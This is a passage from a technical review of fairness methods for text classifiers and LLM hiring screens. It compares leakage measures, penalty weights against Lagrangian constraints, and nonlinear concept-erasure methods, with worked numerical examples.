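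Across methods, the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. These figures are less precise than they look, because the researchers fitted a distribution to the five runs of each method and drew 20,000 random points for each of five groups of methods. All of those points derive from about 40 trained models. The method built to leak could also have distorted the result. Without it, the averages of the other seven methods give a correlation of 0.25 on the tweets and −0.51 on the biographies. Seven points are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that the method with the least leakage will also have the smallest gap.

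The tweets also show that a classifier can leak very little about dialect and still be more accurate on one dialect than on the other. Because the test tweets are balanced and have two labels, the square of the combined gap equals the square of the parity gap plus the square of the difference in accuracy between dialects. The first contrastive method had a leakage of 54.2%, so its parity gap was at most 8.4 points if no better probe exists. Since its combined gap was 11.9 points, its accuracy must then have differed by at least 8 points between the two dialects.

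### Less leakage within one method

A developer who has already chosen a method needs to know what happens as its penalty weight rises. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, tested this. They first train a separate network to predict the attribute, and freeze it. For each text, the program then takes one hidden vector from this network and one from the task classifier. It compares pairs of vectors that come from the same text with pairs that it matches at random. If the two vectors are independent, both kinds of pair have the same distribution. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one to obtain the other:

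minimize: task loss + β × Wasserstein distance

The method needs few attribute labels. For the biographies, the researchers trained the attribute network on 1% of the training data, and it still predicted gender with 99% accuracy. The results on the tweets were:

| β | Accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2% | 8.6 | 86.9% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 6.6 | 81.1% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 7.9 | 81.6% |
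| 20 | 68.6% | 7.9 | 84.1% |

At β = 1, the gap was smaller than for any method in the previous table, although leakage was almost as high as with no debiasing. Raising β to 5 reduced leakage by 5.8 points and the gap by 2.0, but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Leteno and colleagues conclude that the balance between accuracy and fairness gets worse as leakage falls. This is because accuracy fell, since the gap was smaller at every higher weight than at β = 1. Raising β above 5 lowered accuracy further without reducing leakage or the gap. On the biographies, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered accuracy much less, from 82.4% to 81.8%, while leakage fell from 96.5% to 87.4% and the gap from 11.0 to 10.7 points.

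Changing where the penalty applied had a larger effect. When the researchers computed the distance from the two networks' output scores instead of their last hidden layers, leakage on the tweets fell to 64.5%, but the gap grew from 8.6 to 29.8 points. Someone choosing between the two versions by leakage alone would have picked the one with the larger gap.

Recommender systems show a similar pattern. Vassøy and colleagues used ratings from about 6,000 film viewers to test how well a probe could infer a viewer's gender and age from the system's representation of the viewer and from the 40 films it recommended. They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for a probe with no information. When debiasing had lowered the AUC for representations to about 0.6, the AUC for recommendations was close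 to 0.5. Reducing leakage further would probably make the recommendations worse without making them more equal. Two debiasing methods that left the same leakage in the representation also differed in how much their recommendations revealed about the viewer.

Vassøy and colleagues object to using leakage to compare models, though they still found that optimizing representations makes recommendations more similar between groups. They concede that a better probe might find more leakage in the recommendations, since their neural probe sometimes did worse than a simple median. They measured parity rather than error rates, so the study supports only part of the case for limiting unequal error rates.

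### Language models that screen applicants

Recent work on hiring uses large language models directly as classifiers that label each applicant yes or no for an interview. In simple tests, some of these models show almost no gap between men and women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 13 models and found that the difference in acceptance rates ranged from 1.92 points in favor of men for GPT-3.5-turbo to 5.80 points in favor of women for Claude 3 Haiku. The difference was indistinguishable from zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini.

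But the gap depends on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés of IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns. With short prompts that warned against discrimination, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When the prompt included a description of the company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the models affected. A model that stays within a limit on the gap in one test setting may therefore exceed it in another.

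Telling a model to ignore the attribute doesn't solve the problem. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models given Japanese résumés continued to favor women after being explicitly told to disregard name and gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), such instructions partly reduced race and gender bias but moved the answers further from those the models gave when they had no information about race or gender. An instruction can therefore narrow the gap between groups without making the model decide as if it didn't know the group.

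Karvonen and Marks instead edited the vectors inside four open models. For race and for gender, they computed the difference between the two groups' average vectors on a separate synthetic dataset, divided each component by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. For each direction, the edit moves every vector v to the midpoint b between the groups:

v → v − (u·v − b)u

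INLP would set this component to zero. In early tests, doing so left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers chose the midpoint instead. They applied the edit at every layer and text position.

The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, although the directions came from examples with explicit signals such as names. The edit's side effects varied. In the table, MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are from the realistic prompts.

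| Model | MMLU, before → after | Interview rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the increase in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points and had simply added up, the most favored group would have been 12 points above the average, so raising everyone to its rate would have added 12 points. The edit added 13.5. Apparently the edit also made the model more lenient in general, which a limit on the gap would not reveal.

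The résumés aren't labeled by who deserves an interview, so the experiment measures differences in selection rates, not in true-positive rates. If each résumé got the same answer under every name, error rates on these résumés would also be equal, whatever the right answers were. A small average gap is weaker evidence of equal error rates, because opposite changes on different résumés can cancel out. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralize the effect of race and gender on decisions, without necessarily erasing every trace of them from the model. They used a technique from the erasure literature but evaluated it by its effect on interview decisions.

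Other attempts to edit models have been less successful. Nguyen and Tan searched for directions that encode race in Gemma 2B and replaced each applicant's values along them with the average across races. This reduced bias by 37% to 57%. The directions they found for university admissions also helped with hiring, but rewording the admissions prompt could make the method fail. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of language models that make recommendations, a similar edit compressed the gender direction as intended, but the differences between recommendations to men and women also had other sources.

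## A weighted penalty or a stated limit

A developer who has decided what D should measure, whether leakage or a gap in error rates, still has to decide how training will limit it. A penalty weight sets a price. At λ = 0.5, training accepts one more unit of D whenever that lowers the task loss by more than 0.5. A constraint level states an amount, for example that the true-positive-rate gap may be at most 5 points, and training looks for the best classifier within that limit. (He and colleagues' method, with its γ and A, belongs with the penalties.)

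Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable, partly because it weakens accountability. Suppose a company requires a fairness gap of zero. A developer who lowers the penalty weight to gain accuracy relaxes that requirement, but the change looks like ordinary tuning, and nobody has to report the resulting gap. With a stated limit, the developer would have to change the limit itself, which others can see and dispute.

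### Classifiers that no weight can find

Their mathematical objection is that the right classifier may be out of reach at every weight. Suppose training can produce only these three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Error rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 points |
| B | 14% | 10 points |
| C | 16% | 0 points |

If the gap may be at most 10 points, B is the best choice. The penalty method instead minimizes error + λ × gap, which is 10 + 20λ for A, 14 + 10λ for B and 16 for C. B beats A only if λ is above 0.4 and beats C only if λ is below 0.2, so no weight selects B.

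Ramirez et al. show the same thing with a smooth curve. They minimize cos(x), which stands for the task loss, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, where sin(x) stands for the quantity to limit and x is between 0 and π/2. As x grows, the loss falls and the limited quantity rises, so the best allowed point is where sin(x) = ε. For ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6 ≈ 0.524, with a loss of 0.866.

The penalized version minimizes cos(x) + c × sin(x) for a fixed weight c. Its second derivative, −cos(x) − c × sin(x), is negative, so the curve is an arch and its lowest point is at one of the two ends. The penalized loss is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where sin(x) is 0, well within the limit, but the loss cos(x) is at its highest. When c = 1, both ends minimize the penalized loss.

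The theoretically correct weight is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577 in this case. It makes the slope of the penalized objective zero at the right answer, but that point is the objective's maximum on the interval, with a value of 1.155.

If the loss and the limited quantity are both convex, then under mild conditions every limit has a penalty weight that leads to the same solution. With neural networks, they generally aren't convex. The example doesn't show how often real text classifiers have limits that no weight can match, and a developer can't check for this without first solving the constrained problem.

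### The search for a weight

Even if a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 artificial data points, split evenly between two classes, and required its average predicted probability for class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The average was between 50% and 54% with the 14 smallest weights and at least 75% with the other six.

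They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training. With 15 of them, the average matched the 70% target and accuracy was 84%. The closest penalty weight, 2.15, gave an average of 75%, and overshooting the target by 5 points lowered accuracy by 10 points, to 74%.

The two sweeps use the same grid of values, but one varies a weight and the other a step size, so the count of 15 against none is only a rough comparison. The Lagrangian runs that hit the target ended with a weight of about 1.83. A fixed weight of 1.83 would presumably have worked too. The researchers concede that a finer search might find a fixed weight that works, but their point is that nobody knows it beforehand.

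In another test, they wanted a network for recognizing handwritten digits to use at most 50% of its connections. They started with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, then repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to the target from either side. The next runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%, and they accepted the last because it was within a percentage point of the target. The search took seven full training runs, and they say a constrained method needs one. A constrained run took 1.6% longer than a penalized one in this test and 5.2% longer in the 70% test.

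The digits test is better evidence of how much work it takes to search for a penalty weight than of how much harm a poor one does. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so overshooting the sparsity target did no visible harm. The accepted network also slightly exceeded the limit, although three earlier ones had met it.

### The Lagrangian method by hand

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a contest between the model and the weight, which is now called a multiplier:

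minimize over the model, maximize over λ ≥ 0: L_task + λ × (D − ε)

If D is above ε, the maximization can raise λ without end, so no model that breaks the limit can be a solution. If D is below ε, the best λ is zero and only the task loss matters. In practice, the program alternates between two updates:

1. It measures D and changes the multiplier to λ + η × (D − ε), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.
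2. It adjusts the model by one gradient step to lower L_task + λ × D.

A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. Bastings and colleagues used the same idea to hold rationales to a target length.

Suppose the limit on the true-positive-rate gap is 0.05, η is 5 and λ starts at zero. The gaps in this example are invented.

| Step | Measured gap | Gap minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
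| 2 | 0.11 | +0.06 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.06 | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 |

While the gap is above the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on reducing the gap. At step 4 the gap has fallen below the limit, so λ comes down and the model can recover some accuracy. If training settles at step 6, the final λ implies that relaxing the limit by one point would lower the task loss by about 0.007. If λ never stops growing, that often means the model can't meet the limit.

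A true-positive rate counts decisions, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Step 2 therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the average predicted probability or the average loss in each group. A model can keep the gap in the substitute within the limit while the gap in true-positive rates exceeds it.

The multiplier can also overshoot repeatedly. On the cosine problem, the plain method either circles the answer or gets stuck at one end of the interval, so the simplest constrained method fails on the same example as fixed penalties. Ramirez and his co-authors had to damp the updates, and the method then found the right answer at all eight limits they tried. An equivalent remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds (ρ/2) × (D − ε)² to the objective. For ε = 0.5, any ρ above about 1.54 turns the top of the arch into a local minimum. *AL-CoLe* (2025) reports that in a fairness task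 the added term smoothed the multipliers, improved constraint satisfaction and slightly improved accuracy.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) points out that without convexity, the multipliers control only an average over possibly several models. In the example with three classifiers, training might alternate between A and C, whose gaps average 10 points. A developer who kept only the last model could end up with A, whose gap is 20 points.

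### Limits on scores and on decisions

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, put an explicit tolerance on simple classifiers such as logistic regression. Such a classifier gives each person a signed distance d from the boundary between "yes" and "no". With z as the sensitive attribute (0 or 1) and z̄ as its average, they require

−c ≤ average of (z − z̄) × d ≤ c

The middle term is the covariance between the attribute and the distance. For two groups of equal size, it is a quarter of the difference between their average distances, so c = 0.05 lets the averages differ by up to 0.2. The problem is convex, so training finds the lowest possible loss at each c. In tests on income and bank marketing data, lowering c brought the groups' shares of "yes" decisions closer together, and the loss of accuracy was often small.

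But c does not directly limit the difference in decisions. As with LEACE, two groups can have equal averages, and so a covariance of zero, while the classifier accepts far more people from one group than from the other. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between c and the decisions only in experiments.

A limit also doesn't determine how a classifier meets it. In the bank data, the classifiers labeled fewer people under 25 or over 60 as likely customers, but didn't label more of the others as likely customers. Zafar and his co-authors saw that a bank might object to losing customers and proposed reversing the problem, so that the classifier minimizes the covariance while the loss rises by at most a chosen percentage. They relate this to US discrimination law, under which an employer can justify some disparity by business necessity but must keep it as small as possible.

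*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) limits the decisions themselves. For demographic parity, it requires each group's rate of "yes" decisions to be within ε of the overall rate. Two groups' rates can therefore differ by up to 2ε, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes for one version of the method, so setting ε = 0.05 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

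Their method can use any learning algorithm that accepts a separate cost for each possible mistake. Each round has three steps:

1. The program raises the multipliers of constraints that the classifiers so far have broken.
2. It converts the multipliers into costs. With two equal groups and a multiplier of 0.1 on the group that gets too many "yes" decisions, a "yes" for that group costs 0.1 more than before and a "yes" for the other group costs 0.1 less.
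3. It trains a new classifier on these costs.

The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, which avoids the problem of unreachable classifiers. Choosing between A and C by coin flip, for example, gives an average error rate of 13% and a gap of 10 points, which is better than B. However, two people with identical texts may get different answers. Developers who want a single classifier can instead try a grid of multipliers and pick one result, but this approach sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps in training.

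Agarwal and colleagues tested limits from 0.001 to 0.1 on tables of personal data. They could greatly reduce the gap on most datasets with little effect on accuracy. Their original method handles only yes-or-no labels, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with several classes, such as predicting professions.

A limit of exactly zero is an equality constraint. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) shows that Lagrangian methods can handle such constraints if the model is flexible enough, but the theory needs stronger assumptions than it does for a limit above zero.

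### A toxicity classifier with a 2% limit

A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, applies a stated limit to a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Only 1.3% of the comments mention sexuality, and raters marked 37% of those as toxic, a much higher share than for comments overall. A classifier trained without constraints wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of all harmless comments but a much larger share of the harmless ones that mention sexuality. The tutorial therefore minimizes the error rate while limiting the false-positive rate on comments that mention sexuality to at most 2%.

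Ordinary training batches are too small to measure the constraint on the false-positive rate reliably. A batch of 128 comments contains on average 1.7 that mention sexuality, and about one of those is harmless, so the measured rate would jump between 0% and 100%. The tutorial therefore draws a second stream of batches only from comments that mention sexuality, gender identity, religion or race, and measures the constraint on those.

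The constrained classifier had a significantly lower false-positive rate for these comments and only slightly lower overall accuracy. TensorFlow does not discuss whether the rate on test comments stayed below 2%. The groups are also rough because the code searches for strings of letters, so the limit can cover comments that don't mention the group at all. For example, the code counts "straightforward" as a mention of sexuality because it contains "straight", and "decision" as a mention of gender identity because it contains "cis".

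### Why leakage is harder to limit

Calculating an error gap takes only the predictions, the true labels and the group labels. Leakage depends on the best possible probe, which nobody has, so a program that limits leakage has to rely on a probe trained alongside the encoder, as in adversarial training.

If Elazar and Goldberg had set a leakage limit of 52% and checked it with their adversary, which scored 49%, the multiplier would have fallen toward zero, even though a newly trained attacker still reached 56%. Small batches also add noise. With 128 texts, a probe's accuracy has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so one batch can't show whether leakage is 2 or 5 points above chance.

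Song and colleagues (2019) used Lagrange multipliers to limit mutual information, the amount by which seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Since nobody can calculate the mutual information of a complex representation exactly, they limited an upper bound on it. This removes the risk that a weak probe will miss leakage, but the bound can be much larger than the true value.

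In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) wanted to limit the demographic parity gap of every classifier that could be built on a representation. On an income dataset, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.2 required keeping Song and colleagues' bound on mutual information below about 0.0044. The method met that limit, but the actual gap was close to zero and predictions got worse. They then estimated how loose the bounds were and adjusted the limit to compensate. On the same data, this raised the limit to 0.32, about 70 times the earlier figure, even for a stricter gap of 0.08. The adjusted method worked well in tests but lost its formal guarantee. The limit on mutual information then had to be estimated and tuned, much like a penalty weight.

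### Limits that fail on new data

A classifier can meet a limit on its training texts and exceed it on others. Agarwal and his co-authors prove that, under standard assumptions, the possible excess is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a group's size. The possible excess for a group with 100 examples is therefore about ten times that for a group with 10,000.

Luo and colleagues guard against this by testing the finished model on data that training has not used. The user chooses a limit ε and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it. In a second version, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, replace the bound on mutual information with a probe:

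1. The program sets aside part of the data for a final test.
2. On the rest, it trains a representation with the Lagrangian method, using a cautious estimate of the parity gap.
3. It trains a probe to predict the attribute from this representation.
4. On the reserved data, it measures how often the probe answers "yes" for each group and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.
5. If the whole interval is within the limit, it releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

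It doesn't try again after a failure, because with enough attempts a bad model would eventually pass by luck.

Suppose the probe predicts "yes" for 54% of 1,000 people in one group and 50% of 1,000 in the other. The measured gap is 4 points, but with δ = 0.1 the upper end of the interval is 7.7 points, so the representation passes a limit of 8 points and fails a limit of 5. With 100 people per group, the upper end is 15.6 points and the representation fails both limits.

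On three tabular datasets, the method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of 20 trials and returned a solution at least as often. Several older methods, including those of Madras et al. and Song et al., met the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data, especially when the limit was tight. However, with only 20 trials, a method with a true failure rate of 20% would show two or fewer failures in about a fifth of such experiments.

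The guarantee also assumes that the probe is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues approximate it with a probe trained separately from the representation, which is safer than relying on the adversary used in training but can still miss some leakage. The reserved data protect against sampling error but not against a weak probe.

### A benchmark of constrained training

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) uses US census data to compare constrained methods with a penalty. The task is to predict whether a person in Oklahoma earns more than $50,000, with race as the sensitive attribute. The constrained methods limit the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The figures below are test results averaged over ten runs. Separation measures how unequal the error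 rates are, and lower is better.

| Training method | Separation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.168 | 21.2% |

Three of the four constrained methods made error rates more equal than the penalty did, but all three were less accurate. They may be at a different point on the same trade-off curve, so the table doesn't show that constraints give a better balance.

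The switching method reduces the constrained quantity when it is over the limit and the task loss otherwise. Kliachkin and colleagues report that it satisfied its constraint better than the other methods did, yet its error rates were no more equal across groups than those of a model trained with no fairness term. They say the method favored the task loss over the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with how well it satisfied the constraint. A likelier reason is that groups can have equal average losses but unequal error rates.

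In a second test, on people in Virginia with five kinds of marital status, a tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. It met every limit in training but eventually exceeded the one for divorced people on test data. Its results were sensitive to the penalty weight, which took considerable extra computation to tune, while the constrained methods were less sensitive to their settings. The second test therefore supports the practical argument for constraints better than the first. The benchmark also found no algorithm with a proof of convergence for this kind of problem, though software such as *humancompatible.train* (2025) now makes several algorithms easy to try.

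### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and his co-authors do not recommend constraints for every problem. If a developer wants less leakage but has no particular limit in mind, a hard limit makes a sharper distinction than the problem requires. A classifier with a gap of 5.1 points is hardly worse than one with a gap of 5.0, but reaching 5.0 may reduce accuracy a lot, and a penalty takes that loss into account.

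Penalties are also simple because they need only one loss function and an ordinary optimizer, without multipliers that may oscillate. Moderate tuning is often enough to find an acceptable model, and a developer who wants to see the whole trade-off curve has to train at several settings anyway. Neither penalties nor constraints avoid the problem of new data. A developer can train with a penalty and then check the result against a stated limit on fresh data, which keeps much of the accountability but may take several training runs.

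If the limit concerns only decisions, retraining may be unnecessary. In *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023) change some of a trained yes-or-no classifier's answers until the gap is within a chosen level. They choose the changes that reduce the gap most relative to the expected loss of accuracy. Suppose the classifier accepts one applicant with 55% confidence and another with 95% confidence, and both are equally likely to belong to the favored group. Reversing either answer would reduce the gap by the same amount, but the expected loss of accuracy is nine times as large for the second, so the method reverses the first.

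Changing the limit then takes only a new cutoff. The method can make predictions without anyone's actual group, but it needs an estimate of the group from the input. It therefore uses leakage to equalize decisions and leaves the representation as revealing as before.

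## How much accuracy is lost as leakage falls

Making the representation itself reveal less usually lowers accuracy. In a threshold sweep, He and colleagues found such a loss for one word-level method on one task. Linear erasure appears to lose less accuracy, but it leaves most of the information that a nonlinear probe can find. How much accuracy is lost by removing that information too depends partly on the data and partly on the method.

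### The part that no method can avoid

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and Gordon proved that some loss of accuracy is inevitable when groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that belongs to the class. The argument for a yes-or-no task has three steps. Let p be a group's base rate, q the share of the group that the classifier assigns to the class, and e the group's error rate.

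1. Within a group, q can differ from p only because of mistakes, so e(a) ≥ |p(a) − q(a)| and e(b) ≥ |p(b) − q(b)|.
2. The distance from p(a) to p(b) can't be longer than a detour through q(a) and q(b): |p(a) − p(b)| ≤ |p(a) − q(a)| + |q(a) − q(b)| + |q(b) − p(b)|.
3. Putting the error rates in place of the two distances between p and q, and rearranging, gives

e(a) + e(b) ≥ |p(a) − p(b)| − |q(a) − q(b)|

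The last term is the demographic parity gap. With groups of equal size, this gap can't exceed 2L − 1, where L is the accuracy of the best possible probe. Low leakage therefore forces a small parity gap, and a small parity gap forces errors. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other belong to the class:

| Best probe's accuracy, L | Largest possible parity gap | Lowest possible average error |
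|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 30% |
| 60% | 20 points | 20% |
| 70% | 40 points | 10% |
| 80% | 60 points | 0% |

At 80% leakage, no accuracy need be lost, because the true label alone identifies the group for 80% of people. Below 80%, each percentage point of leakage removed raises the lowest possible error by one percentage point.

The bound limits only the sum of the two groups' error rates. At zero leakage, a classifier could give the label to half of each group and misclassify 30% of each. It could also give the label to 80% of each group, classifying everyone in one group correctly but misclassifying 60% of the other.

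The bound applies to test data with these base rates. If the base rates in the test data are equal, the bound is zero, regardless of the training data. The bound is also relative to perfect accuracy, so a classifier that is already wrong 30% of the time might lose no further accuracy.

The same argument applies to tasks with many labels, using half the sum of the differences over all labels. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained an ordinary profession classifier on BERT vectors of the biographies. It was 79.5% accurate, and the shares of men and women it assigned to each of the 28 professions differed by 0.57 in total, half of which is 0.285. If the true professions differ by about as much, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 28.5 points at zero leakage. The overall error rate would then be at least about 13%, the value if all the mistakes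 fell on women, the smaller group at 46.3% of the data.

By this rough estimate, a classifier with no gender information could still be up to 87% accurate. Ordinary classifiers on BERT vectors reach about 80%, which is below this bound, so removing gender information need not reduce their accuracy. It probably will, because gender is itself a clue to profession, but only experiments can show by how much.

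### Spreading each group out

One of the early nonlinear methods lost a great deal. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced FaRM, which builds on a formula for the number of bits needed to store vectors at a given precision:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(nε²) × ZZᵀ)

Z holds n vectors of d numbers each, and ε is the permitted imprecision. Similar vectors need few bits and widely scattered ones need many. FaRM trains a network to transform the vectors so that R is high both for all of them together and within each group. The vectors of women, for example, then no longer form a compact cluster that a probe could recognize. If the developer knows the task in advance, a second version minimizes

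task loss + λ × (R of all vectors − average R within the groups)

The part in brackets can be zero even when the attribute is obvious from the vectors. If every vector in one group were the single number 1 and every vector in the other were −1, both groups would have an average square of 1 and the same R, but the sign would identify each person's group.

On BERT vectors of the biographies, the version without task labels lowered a probe's accuracy for gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to chance. Profession accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggested that profession accuracy fell because gender and profession are highly correlated in this dataset, so removing one removes much of the other. On tweets where dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the same method reduced race leakage from 87.7% to 54.2% and lowered sentiment accuracy by only 0.7 points.

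The loss of accuracy also depends on the task the vectors are used for. After FaRM removed gender from a set of word vectors, the F1 score for identifying parts of speech fell only from 95.2% to 93.0%, but accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 80.9% to 74.6%.

The version that uses task labels appeared not to reduce performance on the biographies, where the F1 for profession was 99.9% with and without it. This result is hard to interpret because accuracy was roughly 80% to 85% in other experiments with all 28 professions. On the tweets, the sentiment F1 fell from 76.9% to 73.2%, while the probe's F1 for race dropped to 0.2 points above its baseline.

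### Removing dimensions

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, shows the trade-off in more detail. It projects the vectors onto a smaller space and discards the rest. The number of dimensions it keeps, called the rank, determines how much it erases.

LEOPARD chooses the projection that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible. It measures the remaining difference with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

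average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

A common measure of similarity is exp(−distance²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. In the earlier example where linear erasure fails, half of group 0 is at −1 and half at +1, while all of group 1 is at 0. The average similarity is 0.568 within group 0, 1 within group 1 and 0.607 between them. The squared MMD is therefore 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, so MMD detects the difference that LEACE misses.

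Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a form of LEACE first and LEOPARD afterwards. On BERT vectors of the biographies, where chance for gender is 53.5%, the combination produced this curve:

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 550 | 82.8% | 76.2% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
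| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Removing the last few points of leakage lowers accuracy by far the most per point. Going from all dimensions to 250 loses about a quarter of a point of profession accuracy for each point of leakage removed. That loss rises to 1.2 points between 250 and 150 dimensions, and to more than 6 between 150 and 50.

Much of that loss of accuracy comes from the method. Without the LEACE step, LEOPARD had to go down to 10 dimensions to reduce gender accuracy to 58.8%, and profession accuracy was then only 53.4%. With the LEACE step, profession accuracy was 70.1% at nearly the same leakage.

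The results on the tweets support the same point. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version of the data in which sentiment and dialect were both balanced, presumably to make the two unrelated. If they are unrelated, the bound is zero. Yet LEOPARD with 15 dimensions lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2% and still left race leakage at 57.2%. FaRM, which they ran on the same data, reached 53.7% leakage with a sentiment accuracy of 73.9%. They acknowledge that a linear projection may have to discard many dimensions to hide an attribute that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

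### Measuring dependence with kernels

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, transforms the vectors nonlinearly and removes the attribute in stages. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which one can estimate from n texts as

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is a table of the similarities between all pairs of vectors. L is a table of the same size, with 1 where two texts belong to the same group and 0 where they don't. H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when texts with similar vectors tend to come from the same group. With a suitable similarity measure, such as the one above, HSIC's true value is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent.

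HSIC can also be understood as a search for smooth functions of the vector that vary with the attribute. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, x² is such a function. For two groups of equal size, HSIC with this L is one eighth of the squared MMD, or 0.044 in the example. LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore penalize nearly the same quantity and differ mainly in how they may change the vectors.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

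1. A small network transforms the vectors to lower their HSIC with the sensitive attribute. At the same time, it tries to keep their HSIC with the original vectors and with the previous round's vectors high. If task labels are available, it also tries to keep the HSIC with those high.
2. The program looks for functions of the new vectors that are strongly related to the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

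Akbari and colleagues tried using a single step with a larger network instead of several rounds, but gender-prediction accuracy stopped falling and began to oscillate before it reached chance. Working in rounds also lets them measure task accuracy and leakage after each round, which gives the whole trade-off curve.

They used stronger probes than earlier studies, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy among the ten. The choice of probe can greatly change the measured leakage. In one test of the single-step version, the neural probes were at chance, while a support vector machine recovered gender for around 80% of biographies.

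The earlier methods did much worse under these probes. On representations from a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, even with the best of them, the probes predicted race 12 points above chance for mention detection and 13 for sentiment, and gender 14 points above chance for biographies. The methods tested included FaRM, whose own evaluation had put accuracy in predicting race within 0.3 points of the baseline on both tweet tasks. Without fine-tuning, probe accuracy was 8 to 12 points above chance for the best earlier methods. Obliviator reduced it to chance in every case and had higher task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of leakage.

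Erasure reduced accuracy less when the method used task labels, especially on the tweets, where Obliviator removed race with almost no loss on either task. This is plausible, because a method without task labels has no way to identify the information to preserve. But using task labels means giving up full removal's advantage of covering tasks nobody has anticipated.

### A check on near-chance leakage

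Zero leakage implies a parity gap of zero for every profession. This gives a way to check the probes, and some published figures fail the check.

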